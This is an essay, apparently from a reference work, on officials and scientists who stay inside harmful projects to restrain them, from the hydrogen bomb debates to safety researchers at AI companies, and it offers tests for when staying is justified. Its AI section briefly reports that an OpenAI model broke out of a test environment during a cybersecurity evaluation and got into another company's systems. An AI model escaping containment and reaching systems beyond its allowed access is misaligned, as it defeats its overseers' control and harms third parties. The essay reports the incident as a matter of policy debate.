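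The Atomic Energy Commission sided with its advisers by three votes to two. But Teller, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and their allies in Congress pressed for the bomb, and on January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on it would continue. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviets, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production.

The opposition may have delayed the hydrogen bomb, but nobody can say by how much. Teller testified in 1954 that the United States would have had it about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given the work moral support in 1945. Recruiting did suffer. Richard Feynman turned down a personal appeal to join, and the director of Los Alamos complained that the coolness of men like Oppenheimer put others off. But Teller's original design did not work, and he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find the idea that made the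 bomb practical until early 1951. With more physicists, the program might have found it sooner.

Oppenheimer stayed on as chairman after Truman overruled him. He was neutral on recruiting, and in late 1950 he led a panel that called the hydrogen bomb a distant prospect and favored work on atomic weapons. When he saw the new design he supported it, and later called it "technically sweet". In 1952 he joined a State Department panel that tried to prevent the first test in the hope of an agreement with Moscow, but the test took place that November. It is hard to find anything he did after January 1950 that made the hydrogen bomb program more restrained.

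Lewis Strauss, who had argued for the hydrogen bomb as a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, compared relying on advisers who opposed it to giving an army to a commander who did not want to fight. That would be a good reason not to put Oppenheimer in charge of building the bomb, but it is a weaker reason not to ask his advice, which Truman had heard and was free to reject.

Truman did not reappoint Oppenheimer in 1952. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, accused him of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing that followed, Oppenheimer said his committee had made it clear that its opposition could not be permanent. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that, in cross-examination, the government's lawyer read him a line from the annex he had signed, which said such a bomb "should never be produced". Oppenheimer conceded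 that the annex had opposed the whole program. In June 1954 the commission, now under Strauss, withdrew his security clearance. The majority cited his character and associations, not his advice, but Galison and Bernstein treat the hydrogen bomb as central to the hearing.

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later judged the committee's advice basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The Soviets tested their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, twenty months after the United States had tested one that a plane could carry, so the Americans could perhaps have waited safely. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. He was in a good position to judge, and Soviet work had begun before Truman's announcement. But even if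 restraint would not have stopped Stalin, York could be right that waiting was safe.

### Bethe refuses, then joins

Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during World War II. In February 1950 he told the laboratory's director that developing the hydrogen bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", but that he might change his mind if war broke out. He and eleven other physicists called for a pledge never to use the bomb first. He also wrote against the bomb in *Scientific American*, and the Atomic Energy Commission had 3,000 copies of the issue burned because it thought his article revealed too much.

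War did break out in Korea that June, and Bethe agreed to consult on the project, still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible. After Teller and Ulam showed that it could probably be built, he joined fully and spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos. He had said from the start that he might work on it if the Russians could get it first, so joining was less of a reversal than it looks.

In a 1968 magazine interview, Bethe said he had worked on the project because somebody else would have done it otherwise, and because he thought he might still be a force for disarmament if he was around Los Alamos. Many moderating insiders would recognize these reasons. He said they had seemed logical, but he sometimes wished he were "a more consistent idealist". He was right that the project could go on without him, as it had in 1950. There is no sign that he restrained it once he was there.

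Bethe's influence came later, in Washington. Eisenhower had considered halting nuclear tests in 1954, after fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them, but gave way when Strauss and the military objected. By 1958 he also had a committee of science advisers. Bethe, a member, led a study that found a monitoring network could detect most secret Soviet tests. That spring Eisenhower proposed technical talks with the Soviets, and Bethe took part in them in Geneva. After the experts there agreed that monitoring was feasible, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. Both countries stopped that fall and did not resume until 1961.

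The link between Bethe's study and that decision is unusually well documented, although public alarm over fallout had also made Eisenhower want a way to stop testing. Bethe's expertise did not always help his case for a test ban. In 1959 scientists who opposed a ban calculated that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavern. Bethe checked the theory, found it sound, and had the embarrassing job of presenting it to the Soviet delegation. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground testing legal.

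The evidence on missile defense is less clear. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had designed the first hydrogen device, explained in an article how an attacker could defeat the planned American defenses with cheap decoys. Bethe also testified to the Senate, which came within one vote of blocking the system in 1969. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defenses to two sites each. The two physicists gave senators a technical case they could not easily have made themselves. But the system was also expensive, and many people living near the proposed sites did not want nuclear missiles there.

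### Sakharov

Sakharov worked willingly on the Soviet hydrogen bomb because he believed that peace required a balance of power. By the late 1950s he was troubled by fallout, and in 1958 he estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill about 10,000 people over thousands of years. That year he tried and failed to stop the Soviet Union from resuming tests. In July 1961 he passed a note to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, arguing against another round of tests. Khrushchev told him in front of others to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work and helped design the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviets exploded that October, which is still the largest ever exploded.

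In 1962 two Soviet laboratories planned separate tests of bombs with much the same design. Sakharov thought the second test would kill many people for nothing, so he appealed to the responsible minister and telephoned Khrushchev. He was one of the most honored scientists in the country, but the test went ahead, and he wept at his desk.

Andrei Sakharov was proud of his part in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. He had passed on a colleague's suggestion that the Soviets accept a ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones to the minister in charge of the Soviet weapons program, who later told him that the leadership was interested. Sakharov may have helped to revive the idea in Moscow. But the Americans had first proposed such a treaty in 1959, and the Cuban missile crisis had given Khrushchev his own reasons to want one.

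In 1967 Sakharov wrote privately to the Soviet leadership, urging it to accept an American proposal to limit missile defenses. It refused to let him publish his arguments. The next year he let an essay on peace and intellectual freedom circulate unofficially, and after foreign newspapers printed it, the government barred him from weapons work. The Soviets signed the missile defense treaty in 1972, but no public evidence connects the treaty with his letter.

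Sakharov spent most of the 1980s in internal exile. Soon after Mikhail Gorbachev let him return to Moscow, he argued at a conference in February 1987 that the Soviet Union should not make arms cuts depend on American concessions over missile defense in space. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, and in December the two countries signed a treaty abolishing them. Other advisers had urged the same step, so it is unclear how much Sakharov influenced the decision. Still, the case that he influenced policy is as strong for this period as for any time before his exclusion.

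### Did German physicists hold back Hitler's bomb?

Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) suggested that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's wartime nuclear research, and his colleagues had deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler, though Jungk later regretted saying so. If this were true, they would be among the most successful moderating insiders in history.

In the second half of 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded them. On August 6 the prisoners heard about Hiroshima. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they had failed to build a bomb because the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, answered that he did not believe this but was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge, a younger physicist, later called it absurd for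 Weizsäcker to speak for all of them.

Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. That night he guessed that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, but the Hiroshima bomb had contained only about 64 kilograms. A week later he gave his colleagues a much better account of how it worked. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had known how to build the bomb and concealed it. But a German army report of February 1942 had given a far lower estimate, so ignorance of the amount needed cannot be the whole explanation.

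Heisenberg also said at Farm Hall that he and his colleagues would not have had the moral courage in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers. That June, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, offered him more support, and he asked for surprisingly little. He may have been holding back, or he may have thought, as the army had already concluded, that no bomb would be ready before the war ended. Heisenberg may well have been glad not to give Hitler a bomb, but he probably never had to choose whether to withhold one.

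Even if Werner Heisenberg had restrained the German project, the Allies would not have known. He visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941, and Bohr came away with the impression that Germany was working hard on atomic weapons. Fear of a German bomb kept Rotblat and many others at work for three more years.

### Did influence require having built the bombs?

Some kinds of influence did require weapons work. Nobody could have advised Eisenhower on detecting secret nuclear tests without access to secret data and a good understanding of explosions, and Bethe had both because of his work on weapons. But he had most of that standing by 1945. Rabi signed the 1949 statement calling the hydrogen bomb an evil thing, then succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee and later advised Eisenhower. Lee DuBridge, who signed the harsher majority statement, became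 Richard Nixon's science adviser in 1969. So opposing the hydrogen bomb did not by itself end a scientist's influence in Washington, and Bethe could probably have had much of his influence without joining the hydrogen bomb project.

Outsiders also mattered, especially to the test ban. In 1958 Linus Pauling, a chemist who had never worked on nuclear weapons, gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The 1963 treaty banned only the tests that spread fallout, which the public feared, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. That outcome fits outside pressure better than the advice of insiders who had hoped to slow the arms race.

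Rotblat's later career falls between Pauling's and Bethe's. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 to discuss disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. His year at Los Alamos gave him friends and credibility among weapons scientists, but he had left before the first bomb was finished. Pugwash participants could discuss test bans and missile defenses with Soviet colleagues when their governments were barely talking, and they often claim some credit for the treaties that followed. But the discussions were private, and their effect is as hard to measure as Sakharov's.

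## When is staying to moderate justified?

Rotblat left Los Alamos and Bethe returned to work on a weapon he had called immoral, both for serious reasons. Several writers have tried to say when such reasons are good enough for a government official. Luban ends his study of the two German lawyers with four reasons to quit and three conditions for staying. Shannon Prince (2021), also a lawyer, replied with three more conditions in *A Good and Virtuous Nature May Recoil*. Dobel wants officials to balance legal duty, personal responsibility and effectiveness. The economist Alex Tabarrok listed four considerations in Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* in January 2026, just after at least six federal prosecutors had resigned over pressure to investigate Renee Good's widow instead of the immigration agent who killed Good.

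### Having influence and using it

All four writers think an official needs some real prospect of doing good. Luban's first reason for her to quit is that she has no such prospect. According to Steve Walker, Dobel thinks that officials who are powerless and ignored "will accomplish little good and probably abet harm." Tabarrok wants the official to say concretely what she can block, document or escalate. Luban thinks she also needs allies, or at least silent sympathizers, to have any room to maneuver. Clark thinks whistleblowers, too, are unlikely to stop wrongdoing from inside if nobody there will back them.

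Luban also requires her to keep using whatever influence she has, though loyalty to colleagues and a sense of professional duty will discourage her from doing so. But her efforts must have some effect. Stephen Walker's efforts no longer did by the time he resigned over Bosnia. His office drafted accurate press guidance every day about who was committing the atrocities, but superiors changed it before the spokesman used it.

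An official in this position need not resign at once. A contributor to the Illinois State Bar Association newsletter advises government lawyers to leave for this reason only if reasonable remedies have failed or none exist.

Luban's second reason to quit is that leaving may also do some good. Tabarrok doubts this, and calls every principled resignation "an adverse selection" because good people leave and bad ones stay. He thinks Richardson's resignation in 1973 worked like a beacon, but asks who would respond to one today. He concludes, without giving evidence, that speaking up inside is currently more effective than leaving. The Adams case is evidence against this, since a judge read what the departing prosecutors had written. Adverse selection also counts against every principled resignation, so it does not help an official decide which ones are worthwhile. For that, she needs to know who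 would replace her and who would listen if she left.

### Keeping one's judgment

Luban's other two reasons to quit are that staying will corrupt the official's judgment and that her presence will help corrupt her colleagues'. He suggests that resisting protects her own judgment, because she has to rehearse her arguments and would be embarrassed to back down later. That is plausible, but Newland argued with her superiors constantly and still felt herself going numb.

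Dobel and Tabarrok disagree about small compromises. Dobel counts them as part of prudence, the political skill an official needs to achieve larger goals, though Walker adds that she must not let prudence become an excuse. Tabarrok thinks small compromises are how people come to do things they would have refused on their first day. The two views are closer than they seem, because according to a summary of Dobel's book *Public Integrity*, staying in usually starts a series of moral compromises. An official can more easily tell whether a compromise is prudent if she writes down beforehand what it is supposed to gain. If she cannot name anything, or the gain never arrives, she is probably just giving way.

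Tabarrok also wants her to decide now which lines she will not cross. Clark found the same advice in several essays from 2016 and early 2017. One writer told officials to write down their lines and remind themselves daily what they were. Another told prospective appointees to find out how far they would have to defend the administration in public.

### Can good results make up for doing wrong?

The criteria conflict on this question. Prince starts from the view that no American government has been morally blameless, so a decent person who waits for a good one may never serve. Her example is Abraham Lincoln. In 1862, after an uprising by the Dakota people in Minnesota, a military commission sentenced 303 men to death, some after five-minute trials. Lincoln had 38 of them hanged, which is still the largest mass execution in American history. Yet someone who cared about justice for Native Americans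 might reasonably have joined his government to help end slavery.

Prince would allow an official to stay on three conditions. Her reason must be urgent enough, as ending slavery was. She must not confuse reducing an evil with committing a moderate amount of it. And she must not do wrong in the belief that her good acts cancel it. Prince compares this last condition to the ancient Egyptian judgment of the dead, which weighed a person's heart against a feather rather than against their good deeds. If the government calls on her to commit evil herself, she must resign, whatever good she is also doing.

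Luban is less strict. He agrees that good acts do not cancel bad ones, but grants that staying may have been right for Lösener. Dobel's balance could also permit his staying, if it gives effectiveness enough weight. Tabarrok thinks obeying an order not to do right is usually a lesser offense than obeying an order to do wrong.

Prince's treatment of Lösener is hard to reconcile with her rule. She says Lincoln committed evil because he had the power to stop every execution, while Lösener mitigated evil because he could only make the laws milder. The distinction is useful because an official who could have stopped something should not take credit for reducing it. But Lösener wrote laws that took away people's citizenship. If that was committing evil, Prince should have said that he had to resign, and if it was not, it is difficult to say what her duty to resign covers.

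Her rule is also too broad if it applies to every wrong. Nearly any official who softens a bad policy has to work on it, so banning all such work would rule out moderation along with atrocity. The rule is more convincing as an absolute ban on taking part in the gravest acts. For lesser wrongs, officials have to compare the results of staying and leaving, and accept that they may still owe something to the people they harm.

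### Five tests, in order

The following tests are this reference's own combination of these criteria. They are for an official whose work contributes to a policy she opposes.

1. Would the job require her to do something that no result could justify? If so, she must refuse, and leave if her superiors will not accept her refusal.
2. Is there a serious and specific harm that she could help to prevent? She should be able to name the decision she hopes to change, the people who would support her and roughly when it will come. In a democracy, she should also be willing to tell her superiors how she is trying to change it.
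3. Would staying do more good than leaving? She has to count what a replacement would do, the respectability she lends the policy and what she could achieve outside.
4. Has she actually used her influence since she last asked these questions?
5. Would someone who has no stake in her staying accept her answers? She should show that person her written limits and agree on a date to look at them again.

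An official should stay only while she passes all five tests. The first comes before the others because no amount of influence can make up for failing it. The second comes before the third because she can't estimate her chance of changing a decision until she can name it. She has to repeat the fourth and fifth because she may pass them in her first month and fail them two years later.

This order differs from Dobel's balance, in which strong effectiveness might make up for weak personal responsibility. In his 1988 review, Dobel complained that Thompson gave no way to weigh prudence against personal moral claims. The order provides one only for the gravest acts, where the moral claim always wins, so the official still has to use her judgment for everything else.

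The second test's openness requirement comes from Dobel's emphasis on law and public accountability. He warns that strong personal conviction can also inspire abuses, as when Oliver North and others in the Reagan administration deceived Congress over arms sales to Iran and aid to Nicaraguan rebels. They were sure they were right, as most moderating insiders are. The requirement does not apply to someone like Moltke, whose government might have killed him for telling it what he was doing.

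The first test requires the official to refuse such an order before she considers resigning. Prince thinks she should resign, but Luban thought in 2016 that officials who refused such orders from a basically lawful government did not necessarily have to quit. Luban's answer is better when she can refuse, because it leaves her superiors to decide whether to dismiss her. McGahn refused to have Mueller removed and kept his job for more than a year afterward.

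### A worked example

Suppose a government plans to close the public clinics in districts that voted against it, which would do 100 units of harm. A senior health official opposes the plan and thinks she has a 10 percent chance of stopping it if she stays. That figure must include only the chance that her presence adds, not the chance that the government would drop the plan anyway or that her replacement would stop it.

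Staying also does harm. She is good at her job, so the preparations run more smoothly than they would under a replacement, which adds 4 units of harm. Doctors and foreign donors trust her, so her presence reassures them that nothing terrible is happening, which she estimates adds another 3 units. She thinks that if she resigns and explains why, there is a 2 percent chance that the publicity will stop the closures.

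Staying: (0.10 × 100) − 4 − 3 = 3

Leaving: 0.02 × 100 = 2

On these figures she should stay, but only by a small margin. If *p* is her true chance of stopping the plan by staying, the two options are equally good when 100*p* − 7 = 2, or *p* = 9 percent.

| True chance of success if she stays | Staying | Leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | Stay |
| 9% | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 8% | 1 | 2 | Leave |
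| 5% | −2 | 2 | Leave |

At 8 percent, she would do more good than harm by staying, but she should still leave because she would do more good outside. Officials who defend staying often argue that they do more good than harm without considering whether they could do more good outside.

An error of one or two percentage points changes the answer, and nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. Insiders also tend to overestimate their influence. If she usually overestimates hers by a factor of two, she should stay only if her own estimate is above 18 percent. The other figures are uncertain too. If several colleagues would resign with her and raise the chance of success outside to 4 percent, the break-even point rises to 11 percent.

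Delay can also mislead her. Suppose the minister postpones the decision for a year. The first year's 7 units of harm are now in the past, so she does the sum again for the year ahead and gets the same answer, 3 against 2. She stays, and the same thing happens the next year. Each decision to stay looks right when she makes it, but after two years she has accepted 14 units of harm for a single 10 percent chance. Thomson's effectiveness trap works similarly. She should have lowered the 10 percent after each postponement, because each one is evidence that her opportunity may never come. She should therefore set a date for leaving before the first year begins.

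### What the sum leaves out

The sum's biggest omission is the harm she does that a replacement would also have done. If she has to draw up the list of clinics, and any competent successor would draw up the same one, that harm counts as zero in the sum, though drawing up the list still adds to her share of the blame.

The total also doesn't show who bears the harm. The 4 units she adds may fall on people who would have been safe under a less competent official.

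The sum also compares only two options, staying quietly and leaving alone, although she usually has more. She could refuse to draw up the list, file a formal dissent, or join colleagues in a threat to resign. If a joint threat is more likely to succeed than either of the first two options, she can choose correctly between them and still miss a better one.

Finally, it puts no limit on what she may do. If the harm she could avert were large enough, the same arithmetic would justify her in having people killed. The limits in the first test should at least rule out killing innocent people, torturing or maiming anyone, and knowingly handing people over to someone who will do these things. Weizsäcker crossed these limits when he approved the deportation of 6,000 Jews, as did Lösener when he drafted the sterilization proposal. Newland did not cross them by editing the travel ban. Lösener's work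 on the Nuremberg Laws is harder to place, but a stricter list would rule it out by including helping to strip a people of their rights.

Some philosophers would allow an official to cross even these limits to prevent a large enough catastrophe, as Walzer did when a community's survival was at stake. But an official below the top is rarely the only person who can prevent one, and she may wrongly believe that she is. She also can't know that a crime will bring the benefit she expects, while the harm to its victims is often certain. And if a government knows she will do anything to avoid a worse outcome, it can always get her to comply by threatening one.

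Keeping to such a limit can lead to deaths. If Lösener was right that proposing sterilization was the only way to keep half-Jews alive, an official who refused to draft the letter might have let them die.

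## How does working at an AI company differ from serving a government?

A safety researcher, who works at an AI company to prevent harm from its systems, can face much the same choice as a dissenting official. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and wrote online that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Others with similar fears stay at Anthropic or at rivals such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their arguments for staying resemble an official's, but some are stronger at a company than in a government, and others are weaker.

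### Nobody elected the company

The main objection to Jeffrey's "shell games" over the troops in Syria was that he overrode an elected president. Voters didn't choose the head of OpenAI, so a researcher who talks her managers out of a release, or even deliberately slows it, doesn't override an electorate. This strengthens the case for staying, because one of the best arguments against restraint from inside doesn't apply to her. She still has ordinary reasons not to deceive the people she works with, and Glover's warning about what daily deception does to a person applies to her too.

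The democratic objection also applies when an AI company's customer is an elected government. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, to run their AI systems on highly classified military networks. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees had signed an open letter against the work. The letter left the decision with the company. An engineer who secretly crippled a system the Pentagon had bought would be interfering with defense policy, as Jeffrey did.

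The researcher holds no public office and has taken no oath like Newland's, so she also lacks one reason for staying that an official has. A country does not need any particular AI company the way it needs a justice department, so she has to justify staying by what she achieves there.

### Rivals can do the work instead

AI companies have competitors that can do what an insider delays, whereas the Pentagon had no rival that could ban transgender soldiers while Mattis delayed the ban. If a researcher persuades her company to hold back a dangerous model for six months, and a rival releases an equally dangerous one after two, the public gains at most two months, and her company may lose customers to a less careful one. Competition therefore weakens the case for staying to slow a company down. It weakens the case for staying to invent safety methods much less, because rivals can adopt a method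 once she publishes it.

Competition also lets managers answer almost any objection by saying that someone worse will get there first. This is the argument about a worse replacement, applied to a whole company, and it needs the same kind of evidence about who the replacement would be.

That evidence changed somewhat in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, and WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. If the companies do slow down together, a researcher who helps her company keep its promise is not just handing work to a competitor. But the promises are voluntary, and each company can abandon its own if it suspects the others are cheating.

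### Somewhere else to go

A safety researcher who leaves an AI company can often continue her work at a university, a nonprofit or a government body, whereas a diplomat who opposes her country's foreign policy can't do the same job for another country. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, has agreements to test unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so its staff can examine some of the same systems from outside the companies.

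This weakens the case for staying, because the researcher loses less of her usefulness by leaving. With a good outside job, she may achieve more after resigning than the health official in the clinics example could. Her prospects also give her more freedom to act while she stays, since she has less reason to fear dismissal. But moving to another company that is building the same thing changes little unless the new employer is really more careful.

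Pay can distort her judgment of all this. If she owns shares that will be worth far more when the company succeeds, she has much more money at stake than the students who misjudged the motorcycle lawsuit, and a motive to believe that the company's work is safe or that her presence makes it safe.

### Safety work can make a release possible

Safety researchers worry about their work as Newland did about her edits to the travel ban. Testing a model and training it to refuse dangerous requests make the model less likely to help someone build a weapon, but also make it easier for the company to release. California law now requires some of this work. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risk and to summarize the risks of a new model before deploying it, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections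 in SB 53* explains. Safety staff supply much of what goes into those documents.

Whether her work reduces the danger depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident if the company releases it as it is. A researcher can cut that to 2 percent, and the company will then certainly release it. If it would have released the model anyway, she has removed 8 percentage points of risk. If it would have held the model back, she has added 2. Let *q* be the chance that it would have released the unimproved model:

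Risk without her work: *q* × 10%

Risk with her work: 2%

She makes things safer only if *q* is above 20 percent. Competition probably raises *q*, so it strengthens the case for repairing a company's products, even though it weakens the case for slowing the company down. But this calculation covers only one model. If each successful release funds a more dangerous successor, *q* must be higher to justify her work.

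An insider's work may protect a harmful project without making it less harmful. This worry is less serious for technical repairs to an AI model than it was for the travel ban. Better drafting helped the ban survive in court without helping the travelers it still kept out, whereas a model that refuses to help with a weapon is less dangerous. The worry is more serious for a report that reassures regulators without changing the model.

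### The harm is a disputed risk

A safety researcher at an AI company usually fears a harm that may never happen, whereas Newland could read the orders she was editing and Lösener knew who would lose their citizenship. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), points out that none of the incidents that the leading companies recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But the danger isn't purely imaginary, since in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

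Uncertainty about the danger makes staying at an AI company easier to defend. Contributing to a small risk is less blameworthy than contributing to an expulsion that is certain to happen, and a researcher who stays may learn that she was wrong about the danger. But other people's doubts excuse her only if they give her good reason to lower her own estimate. If she still thinks, after hearing them, that the work has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive, she is contributing to work with an expected toll of about 80 million deaths.

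A researcher's usefulness at an AI company is also harder to judge than an official's in government. An official who fails to stop a policy can see it take effect. If no catastrophe happens, a researcher may conclude that she helped to prevent one, though the risk may have been tiny. She can more easily check smaller things, such as whether the company delayed a release or fixed a fault after she reported it.

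### Many researchers share the company's aims

Some safety researchers want powerful AI to exist, think somebody will build it soon, and would rather a careful company built it. They may object to the pace or to a particular release, but they do not oppose their employer as Moltke opposed his, so they are not moderating insiders in the full sense. They are more like David Holmes, whose dissent message proposed a better way to carry out American policy in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

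An insider who shares the company's aims probably has more influence, because managers can accept her advice without giving up what they want, and this strengthens the case for staying. But sharing those aims also makes her a less reliable judge of when to leave. Even if she restrains nothing, she can count the project's progress as her success, which someone who joined to restrain a company she distrusted could not do. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, she would also bear more blame if the work turned out to be wrong, because she shared its purpose.

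### Reporting a danger without leaving

A researcher who can warn someone outside the company and keep her job doesn't have to choose between silence and resignation. American civil servants have better legal protection for such warnings than most private employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls on Congress to extend this standard to AI staff, noting that many of the worst AI risks are not yet illegal. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government, it is unclear whether federal law would have protected her.

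Company rules fill part of the gap, but the company writes them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. One of them had risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. That October, Anthropic promised in its safety policy that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously.

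A company may do nothing about a warning it receives. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes a Microsoft engineer who told the board and the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 that the company's image generator was producing violent pictures. Microsoft allegedly kept marketing it without significant changes. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and most colleagues who are wondering whether to object can't tell who is right.

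SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some staff in California stronger rights. It protects employees whose job is to handle critical safety risks from punishment if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on the company's response, and show the reports to directors at least quarterly. According to FindLaw's text of the law, an employee who sues must show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

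On paper, this is better than the State Department's Dissent Channel. But nobody at the company has to rule on whether the researcher is right, as a manager at the nuclear regulator must. The protection also covers fewer dangers than federal employees can report. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes by a largely unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. A warning about the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified unless the employee could show that the same fault threatened far worse harm.

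LawAI identifies other weaknesses. The law excludes contractors, who do much of the testing. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although an employee can also sue for damages. The attorney general has no clear power to step in if the danger breaks no law. The law does let any employee report a violation of SB 53 itself, including a materially false statement by a large developer about catastrophic risks. But it does not list journalists among the people a researcher may tell, though press coverage made OpenAI retreat in 2024.

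The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2, 2026. Insiders can report to the European Commission's AI Office, which should tell them within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Contractors and suppliers can report too. But the protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts come under EU law, according to AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers. Most staff of the big American companies could send a report but would have to rely on the office to keep their names secret.

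Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it was still pending in November. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that he and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which the Senate had not begun to debate by early November.

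| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civil servants | Lawbreaking, waste, or a substantial and specific danger | In force |
| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks; all employees for lawbreaking | A catastrophic risk, or a violation | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | In force for AI since August 2026 |
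| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former AI staff and contractors | A substantial and specific danger, a security weakness, or a violation | Not passed |

Some states are going further. Illinois passed a law, effective January 2027, that protects employees of AI companies, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's whistleblower law already covers reports of substantial dangers even when no law has been broken, and the state's attorney general has invited AI workers to report through a confidential portal. These rules only modestly strengthen the case for staying, because a fully protected researcher can still have nobody to warn who has the power to act.

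### Is a weapons laboratory a closer comparison?

Working at an AI company is in several ways more like working at Los Alamos than like serving in a government ministry. The physicists at Los Alamos had rare skills, were racing a feared rival, mostly believed in the project, and were thinking about a disaster that had not happened yet. A ministry lawyer usually works on a known policy that only her government can adopt, and the government can replace her. The AI companies' new military contracts strengthen the resemblance to Los Alamos.

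The comparison fits less well when we ask who controls the danger. Scientists built the atomic bomb, but Truman decided to drop it. An AI company can decide when to release its model, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, without anyone ordering an attack. A safety researcher's daily work on testing and containment may therefore prevent harm directly, whereas Bethe could not make the hydrogen bomb safe for the people it might hit. In this respect, she has a better reason to stay than he had. Her work writing reports and reassuring regulators, however, is still closer to that of Newland's office.

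The physicists' record also gives a reason to leave. Bethe's later influence in Washington probably owed little to his work on the hydrogen bomb, and a well-known AI researcher might likewise do more by advising governments than by staying at her company. But her knowledge may be out of date within a year if she loses access to the newest systems, whereas Bethe's knowledge of how bombs worked stayed useful for decades.

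## Do safety researchers' reasons for staying at AI companies pass these tests?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, two months before he would have received any shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners.

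Two senior colleagues publicly endorsed his warning and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

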